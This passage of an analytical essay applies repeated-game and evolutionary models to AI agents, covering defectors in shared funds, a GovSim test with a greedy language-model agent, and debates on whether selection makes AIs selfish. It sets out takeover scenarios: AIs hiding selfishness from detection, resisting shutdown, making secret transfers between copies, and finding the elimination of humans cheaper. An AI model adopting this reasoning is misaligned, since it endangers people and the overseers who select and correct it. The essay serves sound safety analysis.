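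The nine could keep contributing, but then the defector does better than they do, and each of them has a reason to copy it. They could also stop contributing. That would deprive the defector of 1.8 per round, but the nine would lose a combined 7.2.

Such a threat can deter a player that weighs the consequences. Defecting brings 1.8 once and nothing afterwards, while contributing brings 1 in every round, so a discount factor of 0.44 is enough to sustain cooperation. But a player may still defect, perhaps by mistake or because its goals make it indifferent to the threat. The others must then either carry out the threat or let the defector profit.

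A group could also decide in advance to tolerate a few defectors and stop contributing only if one more player defects. The table shows what this would mean for the ten players.

| Defectors tolerated | Gain of each contributor | Gain of each defector | Lowest sufficient discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
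| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | none |

The group can survive four defectors if the rest are patient. But everyone would prefer to be one of the four, so deciding who has to contribute is like a game of chicken.

Tolerance can also make a defector stronger than the others. If all ten players save what they gain, a single defector's share of the total approaches 20%, because the defector gets 1.8 of every 9 units. The danger is greater if wealth produces more wealth. A defector whose resources grew by 18% per round while everyone else's grew by 8% would own more than the other nine combined after 25 rounds.

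A defector can therefore harm a group by gaining strength or by setting off retaliation that ends cooperation for everyone. It might also do irreversible damage by itself, leaving the group no chance to respond.

### Reciprocity in large groups

In 1988 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson studied whether reciprocity, which works well between two players, could also sustain cooperation in large groups. *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma* (Eriksson and Lindgren, 2004) explains that each player in this model cooperates as long as a certain number of others do. The strictest players stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects.

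Suppose 90% of a population are strict reciprocators, 10% never contribute, and groups form at random to play the shared-fund game. A reciprocator does worse in the first round than it would by defecting. It can make up the loss only if everyone else in its group is also a reciprocator, because otherwise cooperation ends after that round. The next table shows how long the game must last for reciprocators to do better on average than defectors, if players do not discount later rounds.

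| Group size | Chance that all other members reciprocate | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 4 |
| 20 | 14% | 8 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 169 |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 33,000 |

*A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) explains that when reciprocators tolerate many defectors, the group instead tends to settle into a stable mixture in which most members contribute nothing. The paper's example is public radio in the United States, where a small fraction of listeners pay for a service that everyone can use.

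Strict reciprocity also has trouble getting started, because the first few reciprocators rarely meet one another. Boyd and colleagues calculate how closely related group members must be for cooperation to spread, on a scale where 0 means that groups form at random. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds, and a cooperator gains as much per round when its group just reaches the required level of cooperation as it would lose by cooperating alone. Their approximation gives a minimum relatedness of about 0.10 if players require 40% of the group to cooperate, and 0.26 if they require 80%. Copies of one AI would be close to 1 on this scale, so they might start cooperating on strict terms much more easily than unrelated agents.

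### How retaliation spreads among strangers

Retaliation can reach players who have never met the original defector. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that fear of this can keep a community of strangers cooperating. In each round, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma. Players do not recognise one another and see only what happens in their own pair. Everyone cooperates at first, but a player who encounters a defection defects against everyone from then on.

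At first, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round. In a population of 1,000, one defection would turn about 64% of players into defectors after ten rounds and 98% after twelve. A patient player considering defection would foresee that this retaliation would eventually reach it too.

The players must also be willing to pass the retaliation on. Someone betrayed in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and may be tempted to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains that players will resist this temptation and follow Kandori's strategy only if they lose enough when exploited, and that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

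A milder punishment removes this difficulty. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) proposes one in which all players see the same random number after each round, and some numbers trigger an amnesty, when everyone forgives past defections. The chance of an amnesty is set so that a player neither gains nor loses by starting an outbreak of defection. Once an outbreak has begun, one more defector does less damage than the first did, so players prefer to retaliate. The paper also shows that sufficiently patient players can manage without the random number. The amnesties allow a community to recover from occasional mistakes.

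A player who always defects is a more serious problem, because it starts a new outbreak of defection after every amnesty. Players who suspect that several others always defect may see no point in cooperating again, even when everyone is supposed to forgive.

Retaliation against strangers also fails in some kinds of trade. In Pei's example, buyers and sellers meet at random. A buyer gains 1 by trusting an honest seller, loses 1 by trusting a cheat, and gets 0 by refusing to buy. After being cheated once, a buyer who thinks nearly all other sellers are honest does better to keep buying. If people bought services from many AIs they could not tell apart, one cheating AI might therefore go unpunished. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found that large communities of this kind can stay honest if buyers wait to retaliate until they expect cheating to be widespread.

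### When anyone might be a defector

Players in a large group may not know how many of the others, if any, always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that this uncertainty can make cooperation impossible when players are anonymous, no matter how patient they are or how well they can observe one another.

In a large group, an ordinary member could copy a committed defector and the others would hardly notice, because one more defector than expected is not unusual. Ordinary members must have no reason to do this, so committed defectors cannot do much better than ordinary members. But in the shared-fund game a defector always gets 1 more than a contributor in the same round, so the gap can be small only if ordinary members rarely contribute.

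The proof gives an upper limit on cooperation. In a very large version of the shared-fund game, where each player has the same small, independent chance of being a committed defector, ordinary members can contribute at most 38% of the time if the group has ten committed defectors on average. The limit falls to about 12% with an average of 100 defectors and about 4% with 1,000.

The result depends on members not knowing how many defectors there are. If ten players knew that exactly one of them was a defector, the other nine could tolerate that player, as in the first table, and treat defection by anyone else as a violation. The result also assumes that any punishment affects the whole group, an assumption the same economists later dropped.

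### The chance that at least one agent defects

If a single defector could do irreversible harm, such as releasing a deadly pathogen, the group would need every member to cooperate. Suppose each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of defecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one defects is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is 63% for 100 agents and 99.3% for 500. To keep the overall risk for 500 agents at 1%, each agent's chance of defecting would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

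The independence assumption means that knowing one agent will defect doesn't change the probability that the others will. This fits copies of one AI poorly, because they share whatever goals they acquired in training. The table shows three ways 500 agents could each have a 1% chance of defecting, assuming that copies of the same model either all defect or all cooperate.

| The 500 agents | Chance that at least one defects | Average number of defectors if any defect |
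|---|---|---|
| 500 unrelated models | 99.3% | 5 |
| 10 unrelated models with 50 copies each | 9.6% | 52 |
| 500 copies of one model | 1% | 500 |

Every row averages five defectors, but when the agents are copies, defection is less frequent and involves the whole group. Real copies would probably fall between these extremes, since they work on different tasks and receive different instructions. If an unusual input causes an agent to defect, its copies may behave well because they never see that input.

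Requiring several agents to approve a dangerous action helps only if they are independent enough. Suppose a harmful action needs three defectors instead of one. Among 100 independent agents, each with a 1% chance of defecting, the risk falls from 63% to 8%. Among 100 identical copies, it stays at 1%, because either all of them defect or none do.

Copies also change the problem of not knowing which agents will defect. If either all the copies are committed defectors or none are, an ordinary copy can't pretend to be one of a few defectors, because the others would notice that it was the only one acting that way.

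### A greedy newcomer among AI agents

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested how well groups of language models manage a shared resource, using a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the agents can catch 10 tons each from a full lake without reducing the stock. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, about grazing land and river pollution, use the same mathematics.

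Most of the 15 models tested ruined the resource almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. The researchers then let four GPT-4o agents establish habits for three months before adding a fifth, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

| Measure | Without newcomer | With greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
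| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average amount gained per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality between agents (100 = fully equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Harvests above the sustainable level | 10.8% | 15.7% |

A single greedy agent can do this much damage because the stock takes time to recover. If the other four caught 10 tons each and the newcomer caught 30, only 30 tons would remain, which would grow to 60. The same five catches would then total 70 tons, more than all the fish in the lake.

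In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month, then gradually took less after the others discussed the problem with it. Conversation seems to matter beyond that run, since in a separate test with four of the better models, agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22% more. Agents that could talk hardly ever discussed punishment, and the simulation gave them no direct way to fine or expel anyone.

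The experiment is weak evidence about how often a defector destroys cooperation. Groups survived in 8 of 15 runs without the newcomer and 5 of 15 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were also unstable even without the newcomer, and the models are now more than two years old. Many models failed because they did not foresee the effects of their own harvests. In tests across nearly all the models, groups survived an average of four months longer when agents were reminded what would happen if everyone took too much. Stronger models might avoid such mistakes, but a stronger newcomer might also be better at exploiting the group.

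Researchers have since looked for ways to protect such groups. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in the GovSim setting and cites recent work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among AI agents.

### Punishing only the defector

A group can keep cooperating without tolerating a defector if it can punish that defector alone. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that when a large group probably contains some committed defectors, cooperation can survive only if the group can punish in this way, holding a defector's payoff below the average.

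In the shared-fund game with one defector, players gain 0.9 on average. A fine of more than 0.9, paid to the other players, would push the defector below this average. Rewarding contributors with voluntary gifts would not work. The nine contributors could pay one another, but they would still gain no more than 0.8 on average, while the defector kept its 1.8. The contributors need a way to take something from the defector against its will.

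Players can sometimes use a separate relationship to discipline a free-rider without withholding contributions from everyone. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people contributed to a shared fund and then played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little, and low contributors gave more to the fund after both neighbours had defected against them.

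Expulsion is another form of targeted punishment. If the ten players expel their defector, the remaining nine contribute 9 units, share 18, and gain 1 each, as they did before the defection. In other groups, losing a member hurts those who remain, which makes them reluctant to carry out the threat. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expulsion can sustain cooperation even then. The threat would be weaker against an AI that could return under another name, like the players in an earlier section who could restart with new partners.

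A group has to identify a defector before it can punish or expel it. Suppose the ten players threaten to stop contributing forever if they detect a defection. If they detect every defection, the discount factor needed to deter it is 0.44. This rises to 0.89 if they have a 10% chance of detecting each defection, and to 0.99 if they have a 1% chance. Larger fines can make up for poor detection if the defector can pay them. At a 10% detection rate, a fine would have to exceed 8 units to outweigh the 0.8 units a player gains by defecting once.

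Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, cites political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can protect shared resources under certain conditions, including small groups, clear boundaries, good monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated violations. He compares AI development with past arms control agreements on eight points and considers it less favourable to coordination on most of them.

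Reputation could reduce the need for central monitoring, because agents could refuse to help known defectors. But an agent may belong to several groups with conflicting interests. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) finds that reputation within a small group can undermine cooperation in the larger group around it. For example, an AI might earn the trust of other AIs at its company by helping them at everyone else's expense. In *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) object that this model lets agents exchange help only within their own small group. Reputation may therefore work better among AIs that regularly need help from outsiders.

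### When several defectors act together

Defectors can also coordinate. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) shows how punishing each defector differently can prevent this, using an example of three people who decide every month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella share at first. Bella would prefer to share with Carol, and Carol would prefer sharing with Bella to being alone, so both would gain by leaving Ann out. But if they do, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would then get a payoff of 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 every month, so she refuses if her discount factor is at least one half. Carol would still agree, but she cannot do it without Bella.

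By the same reasoning, the threat to stop contributing to a shared fund has a weakness. Once everyone has stopped, all ten players would gain by agreeing to start again. If they can act together, they have no reason to carry out the punishment, so a defector has less reason to fear it. A punishment that benefits some members at the defector's expense avoids this problem.

Such methods can break up a coalition unless its members' interests are very closely aligned. Copies of an AI would be hard to turn against one another if they all wanted the same outcome and did not care which of them achieved it. If each copy also wanted to protect itself, as Omohundro expects, offering to spare one and punish another might divide them. Ali and Liu find that payments between coalition members help them resist punishment only if the payments are secret, so hidden transfers of money or computing power between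 AIs could be a warning sign.

### A defector stronger than the rest combined

These remedies assume that the group can impose its decisions on the defector. If one member is stronger than all the others together, it can refuse to pay a fine and resist expulsion. Better monitoring would let the others see what it was doing but wouldn't help them stop it, and a bad reputation would matter only if the member needed their cooperation. Likewise, in the coalition model discussed earlier, no alliance can eliminate a member that holds more than half of the total power.

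The weaker members can still stop contributing, but this harms the defector only if it values the fund. In the example, they would lose 7.2 per round to deprive it of 1.8. If the defector could earn more by using the resources without them, threatening to stop would not deter it.

A strong defector would not necessarily end cooperation among the others. If it takes only an equal share of the fund, the nine contributors still gain 0.8 each, so they do better to keep contributing than to stop. It could take up to 9 of the 18 units before their gain fell to zero. The contributors could also keep punishing one another for defecting, because a weak member that copied the strong one would lack the power that protects the strong one. The arrangement would then resemble the taxation described earlier.

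To prevent this outcome, the group must act while it is still stronger than the defector. In the example where the defector's resources grew by 18% per round, the other nine would have had 24 rounds to do so. But the damage in any one round would be small, and each of them would prefer to leave the fighting to the others.

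## Evolution among unequals: which strategies spread

In most of the models so far, players work out which strategy serves them best. A strategy can also spread without anyone planning it, because agents that follow it survive, multiply or attract imitators. This kind of selection shaped animals, and some researchers expect it to shape AIs too. If they are right, how AIs treat weaker agents could depend on which behaviour spreads fastest, whatever their designers intended.

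### Evolutionary stability and the hawk-dove game

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can outcompete it. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives a test for stability. Either the common strategy does better against itself than the alternative does against it, or the two do equally well and the common strategy does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself.

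The main example is a contest between two animals over a resource. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "dove" makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. Suppose the resource is worth 4 units and an injury does 12 units of harm. Two equally strong hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 12, so they each average −4. Two doves settle peacefully and each average 2.

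| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −4 | 4 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 2 |

The payoffs are those of a game of chicken, but animals inherit their behaviour, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. If 10% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 3.2 and a dove 1.8, so hawks become more common. If 60% are hawks, a hawk averages −0.8 and a dove 0.8, so hawks become rarer. The population settles where one third are hawks, or where every animal fights a third of the time. Both types then average 1.33. Every animal would get 2 in a population of doves, but selection can't maintain such a population because a single hawk in it would get 4.

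Animals can avoid these fights by following a convention, such as letting whoever arrived first keep the resource. Each animal arrives first about half the time, so it averages 2. A hawk that ignored the convention would win 4 when it arrived first and average −4 when it arrived second, for an overall average of 0.

The result changes when one animal is stronger. If the stronger animal wins a fight with probability *p*, fighting a hawk brings it 4*p* − 12(1 − *p*), while retreating brings 0. It therefore gains by fighting a hawk only if *p* is above 0.75, the same threshold the earlier deterrence formula gives if the attacker loses nothing merely by launching an attack. At 0.6, fighting a hawk would bring it −2.4, so two conventions are possible. Usually the weaker animal gives way, but the stronger one could also give way to a weaker opponent that always fights. Maynard Smith and Parker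 call the second convention paradoxical and think it unlikely in nature.

The paradoxical outcome disappears when the stronger animal's chance of winning is above 0.75. An animal that wins 90% of its fights gets an average of 2.4 from fighting a hawk and 4 from attacking a dove, so attacking is better in either case. The weaker animal would average −10.4 if it fought back, so it retreats and the stronger one takes everything without a fight.

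This assumes that both sides know which is stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker expect serious fights to continue where animals have imperfect information about this, and AIs might often have imperfect information too.

Which strategies spread can also depend on how the population's ancestors behaved. Among equals, a population of "retaliators", which are peaceful unless attacked, can keep hawks out. But Maynard Smith and Parker report that the same game has another stable result, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which attack but run away from anyone who fights back.

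### Why cooperation rises and falls

Doves can become more common among retaliators by chance, because the two do equally well while everyone is peaceful. With the payoffs above, hawks would gain from attacking once doves made up more than three quarters of the population.

The same weakness affects the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament in which each game lasted 200 rounds. Tit for tat won, and Axelrod argued that evolution would probably favour strategies like it. But Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no fixed rule of play, including tit for tat, is evolutionarily stable in this game.

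The table shows why. It lists average totals for a whole game, using the payoffs from the opening section and a 90% chance that each round is followed by another.

| | Against tit for tat | Against unconditional cooperation | Against permanent defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat gets | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperation gets | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Permanent defection gets | 14 | 50 | 10 |

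As with grim trigger, a lone defector gets 14 while everyone else gets 30, so defection does not spread. An unconditional cooperator gets 30 like everyone else, so selection neither favours nor removes it, and unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance. Once they exceed about 44% of the population, a rare defector gets more than 30 and starts to spread, mainly at their expense. If tit for tat still makes up more than about 6% of the population when the unconditional cooperators are gone, tit for tat can recover; otherwise everyone ends up defecting.

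Cooperation can return in a similar way. Among permanent defectors, a player that defects first and then copies its opponent does no worse than the rest, because it never meets anyone who cooperates and so always defects too. Such players can also multiply by chance. Once they reach about 10% of the population, a newcomer that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent does better than the defectors.

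García and van Veelen's *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that a path of this kind leads out of every equilibrium if games are likely enough to continue. A harmless new strategy can always drift in and give an advantage to a second one that could not have spread alone. Their *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) simulates populations of 512 and 1,024 players that start out always defecting, and finds that cooperation repeatedly rises and collapses. In these simulations, players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and small random changes can turn any strategy into any other, however complicated.

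García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not end these cycles, and that how new strategies arise matters more. Extortion can help cooperation get started, but it is never a stable outcome of evolution either.

Occasional mistakes can make a strategy evolutionarily stable. Without them, two strategies that differ only in how they respond to defection get the same payoffs among cooperators, because nobody defects. If players sometimes defect by accident, the two strategies can earn different payoffs, and selection can favor one over the other. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a fixed strategy can then be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Permanent defection meets this condition and some cooperative strategies can too, so mistakes do not ensure that cooperation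 will win.

### How partner choice isolates bullies

In these games, agents meet at random. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the Bullies*, studied what happens when weaker agents can choose their partners. They simulated 20 agents ranked by strength. Each round, every agent visits another and the two play a hawk-dove game. A hawk gets 1 against a dove, which gets 0.4. Two doves get 0.6 each. If two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one gets *f*, which is between 0 and 1, and the other gets nothing.

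The agents learn by a simple rule. When choosing whom to visit and how to behave as a visitor or host, they repeat what has worked before, with occasional random choices. Each simulation lasted a million rounds.

When *f* is below 0.4, the agents settle on a convention that avoids fights, in which visitors fight and hosts yield, or the reverse. At 0.4, the strongest agent gains as much from fighting a hawk as from yielding to it, and above 0.4 it does better by fighting, whatever its opponent does. This threshold corresponds to the 0.75 threshold in the earlier example.

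Foley and colleagues compared three versions of the game.

| Version | Meetings in which both fight | Who earns most |
|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, fixed ranks | 31% | The strongest agents |
| Chosen partners, fixed ranks | Very few | Weaker agents |
| Chosen partners, ranks based on past payoffs | About 11% | Nobody in the long run |

When meetings are random, the convention breaks down once *f* reaches about 0.7. The stronger half of the population then always fights and the weaker half always yields.

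When agents can choose whom to visit, most keep to the convention however large *f* is. They learn to avoid bullies and visit hosts who yield. Always-aggressive agents never make up more than about 20% of the population. Weaker agents attract more visitors, and because hosts earn something from each visit, the weak end up with more than the strong.

In the third version, strength depends on what an agent has earned, so an isolated bully also loses its power. As it falls in rank, it learns to yield to visitors again. This makes it popular and raises its earnings until it is strong enough to bully again. Every agent goes through this cycle, and over time they all spend about the same amount of time at each rank.

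The weaker agents manage this without an alliance, because each one avoids the bully for its own benefit. In the previous section, by contrast, each member of a group preferred to let the others punish a defector.

But the bully loses power only because it needs visitors. Suppose *f* is 0.6. An ordinary agent gets 1 from its own visit each round and 0.4 from an average of one visitor, or 1.4 altogether. A bully gets 0.6 from each visitor, but once visitors stay away, it gets only the 1 from its own visit. If its own machines earned it another 0.5 per round, it would get 1.5 and stay ahead of ordinary agents, like a superintelligence that could do without human trade. The model also gives hosts no way to turn a bully away, so even an isolated bully can keep taking from them, and it doesn't allow any agent to eliminate another.

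A bully can stay powerful for a very long time when agents change partners more slowly than they change their behaviour. Foley and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the rich often keep getting richer in real societies, even though people can in principle choose whom they deal with.

### Strong and weak partners in nature

Plants such as soybeans house bacteria in small swellings on their roots. The plant feeds the bacteria, which turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Converting nitrogen takes energy, so bacteria that don't do it can put more into their own growth. The plant punishes these defectors by reducing the oxygen supply to their swellings, which limits how much they can multiply, while it keeps getting nitrogen from the rest.

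Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, some of which could easily swallow them. A predator that did so would lose a useful service for one small meal. Cleaners are also tempted to cheat, because they prefer a client's protective mucus to its parasites. Clients discourage cheating by how they respond to a bite. Those that can reach several cleaners often go elsewhere, while those with only one cleaner nearby tend to chase it.

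Ethiopian wolves can walk among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone. The wolves seem to catch rodents more easily near the herd, and they would lose this advantage if they attacked the young.

Lions show what can happen when a weaker animal has nothing to offer a stronger one. A male often kills cubs fathered by other males, because their mother is then ready to mate again sooner. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, cites an estimate that this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would lose out to one that made them kill other males' cubs.

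In the peaceful cases, the stronger side gets something from the weaker side that it can't easily produce itself or take by force. The weaker side would lose this protection if the stronger side found a better source, as with taxation.

### What nature suggests about misaligned AI

Such cases have inspired an argument that even a misaligned AI would probably leave humanity alive. Species with conflicting interests rarely wipe each other out on purpose. More often they help, avoid or ignore each other. Humans benefit from bees, avoid jellyfish and ignore most plankton, although they could do great harm to all three. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid one or find ways to cooperate. Communication could help too, since humans might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if the two could talk. On this view, greater capability alone is no reason to expect an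 AI to choose destruction more often than animals do.

However, reducing the resources every option requires can change which one is best. Suppose avoiding humans uses 2 units of an AI's resources and eliminating them uses 10, but elimination also brings it land worth 3 units. Avoidance has a net payoff of −2 and elimination −7, so the AI avoids them. If it becomes so capable that both options use a tenth as much, the payoffs become −0.2 for avoidance and 2 for elimination. The AI now prefers elimination, because it uses fewer resources while the land is worth as much as before.

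A stronger species can also destroy weaker ones out of indifference. People have destroyed many rainforest species by using the land for something else. The species alive today are also a biased sample, because they exclude those that stronger competitors wiped out.

### Whether selection would make AIs selfish

Hendrycks draws the opposite lesson from biology. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AIs will probably meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the most successful.

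Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. He imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to win more business. Likewise, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

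Even a small advantage compounds. If 1% of AIs are selfish and they produce 10% more copies per generation than the others, they will be the majority after 49 generations. Hendrycks notes that AI generations could eventually take minutes.

Biologists have several explanations for why cooperation evolves anyway, but Hendrycks doubts that they would help humans. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer, and he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection can favour helping a relative if the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an act that loses the helper one unit of fitness can spread if a sibling gains more than two. For identical copies of an AI, any gain above one unit would be enough. Between an AI and a human, relatedness is effectively zero, so kinship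 would lead AIs to favour one another. Groups that cooperate internally can also outcompete other groups, but a group of AIs would gain by including humans only if the humans contributed something.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but note that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction, and people decide which AIs to develop, copy and withdraw, so they can select against selfishness in the same way. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because engineers plan changes, redesign whole systems and borrow ideas from competitors.

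Bred AIs could still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army might do the same with AIs. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that commercial competition must favour dangerous products. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and governments regulated it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

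Airline passengers want their own flight to be safe, but someone who buys an AI may gain from behaviour that harms others, as in the example of the company that tells its AI not to get caught. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and its workings are harder to understand. They reply that breeders domesticated animals long before anyone knew about DNA.

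An AI could also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already need to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce the selfishness, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their designers managing to stop it.

How likely that is depends on how well people can detect selfishness. In the example with the 10% advantage, selfish AIs slowly decline if people find and delete 10% of them in every generation. If people find only 5%, selfish AIs still take over, but in 105 generations instead of 49. Selection would also favour selfish AIs that are harder to detect, so the detection rate could fall over time.

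People may also become less careful. In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, they check an AI's work closely at first, then stop after months or years without a serious error. This resembles the drift from tit for tat to unconditional cooperation. Checking seems unnecessary as long as the AIs behave well, and once people stop checking, an AI that behaves badly can do better than the others.

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs would become selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for money and computers without human supervision. They call this "going feral". They disagree with Hendrycks mainly about whether competition will lead people to give up control over which AIs spread.

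Their paper also sets aside an argument that does not depend on evolution, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Boudry rejects that argument in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), saying it makes contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. If he is wrong, carefully bred AIs could still turn against people.

### When selection might stop

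A single superintelligence with no competitors would not meet Lewontin's conditions, because there would be no variation for selection to act on. Identical copies would not change this. DNA repair leaves at most about one error per ten billion base pairs copied, which is still enough for evolution. A computer, by contrast, can compare a copy with the original and delete the copy if even one bit differs.

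Copies could still diverge through experience. If some began to value their own survival more than the common goal, and could copy themselves without permission, selection would start again. A superintelligence could try to prevent this by fixing its copies' goals and checking them regularly. Boudry and Friederich expect that an AI far more intelligent than humans would plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

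Fixing its goals would also preserve the effects of any earlier selection. If competition among developers had already favoured an AI that cared little about people, that AI would stay indifferent after the competition ended. An AI that had come to care about people could keep protecting them without losing ground to a more ruthless competitor.

Selection among several superintelligences could continue even if none of them ever changed or copied itself. Suppose two begin with equal resources. One reinvests all its income and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends part of its income on protecting humans and grows by 9%. After 100 years, the first has 71% of their combined resources, and after 500 years it has 99%.

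The gap would stop widening if they ran out of new resources to claim and neither could take what the other had. They could also agree to set aside equal shares for humans, which would remove the ruthless one's advantage. But the ruthless one would have no reason to accept unless its rival could offer it something in return or threaten it, and the rival's position would weaken every year they waited.

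## Caution towards unseen and possibly stronger intelligences

A superintelligence that had outgrown humans and every AI it knew of might be wrong to conclude that nobody could punish it. It might later meet something stronger from another part of the universe, or it might be inside a simulation whose operators are watching it. Distant agents it will never meet might also predict its conduct and act on the prediction. Each possibility gives it a selfish reason to treat weaker agents well, but the same uncertainty could lead it to hide, or to destroy any newcomer as soon as it detects one.

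### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. These could include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulation operators, and gods.

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several separate ways it could. The universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and some theories of physics imply other universes too. Advanced civilisations could also run vast numbers of simulations of histories like ours. Anyone who seems to live in such a history might be in a simulation, which would need at least one simulator. He also cites religious grounds and the superintelligences that humans may create. He is much less confident that there are other civilisations in the observable universe.

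Most of the host might therefore be unable to reach Earth, but it could still have some influence here. Suppose a superintelligence on Earth wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere. A distant civilisation predicts whether this AI will spare weaker agents, and makes some paperclips if it predicts that the AI will. An AI that understood this would have a reason to spare them, even though no signal passed between the two. It would have no such reason if it cared only about paperclips in its own region. The reason also disappears if the AI follows causal decision theory, because its actions cannot change the prediction.

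Direct contact could also come later. A young civilisation might eventually meet an older one, and a simulation's purpose might require its simulator not to interfere for a while. So a superintelligence that had not yet been punished could not be sure that it never would be.

### How norms might arise

Bostrom suggests several ways that members of the host might come to share norms. Advanced societies might converge on the same values, perhaps with the help of AI advisers. Failed attempts to align AIs might nearly always produce AIs with the same goal. Members that meet could develop customs as humans have, and those that cannot might coordinate by modelling one another's choices. Even enemies may want a common rule, as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

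Bostrom distinguishes prudential reasons to respect such norms from moral ones. A passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. Such a moral reason would not sway a superintelligence without moral motives, but Bostrom expects any superintelligence to act on prudential reasons. He also thinks the host may care less about a newcomer's exact goals than about whether it cooperates and whether limited resources would satisfy it. Humans, for example, would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred.

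*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens want and whether very different minds would reason alike. It considers three sources of norms, all of which could fail: contact, bargaining over influence, and coordination without contact. Contact may produce orders instead of norms if one side is far stronger. Bargains are hard to keep when messages take thousands of years to arrive, and coordination without contact requires minds similar enough to predict one another.

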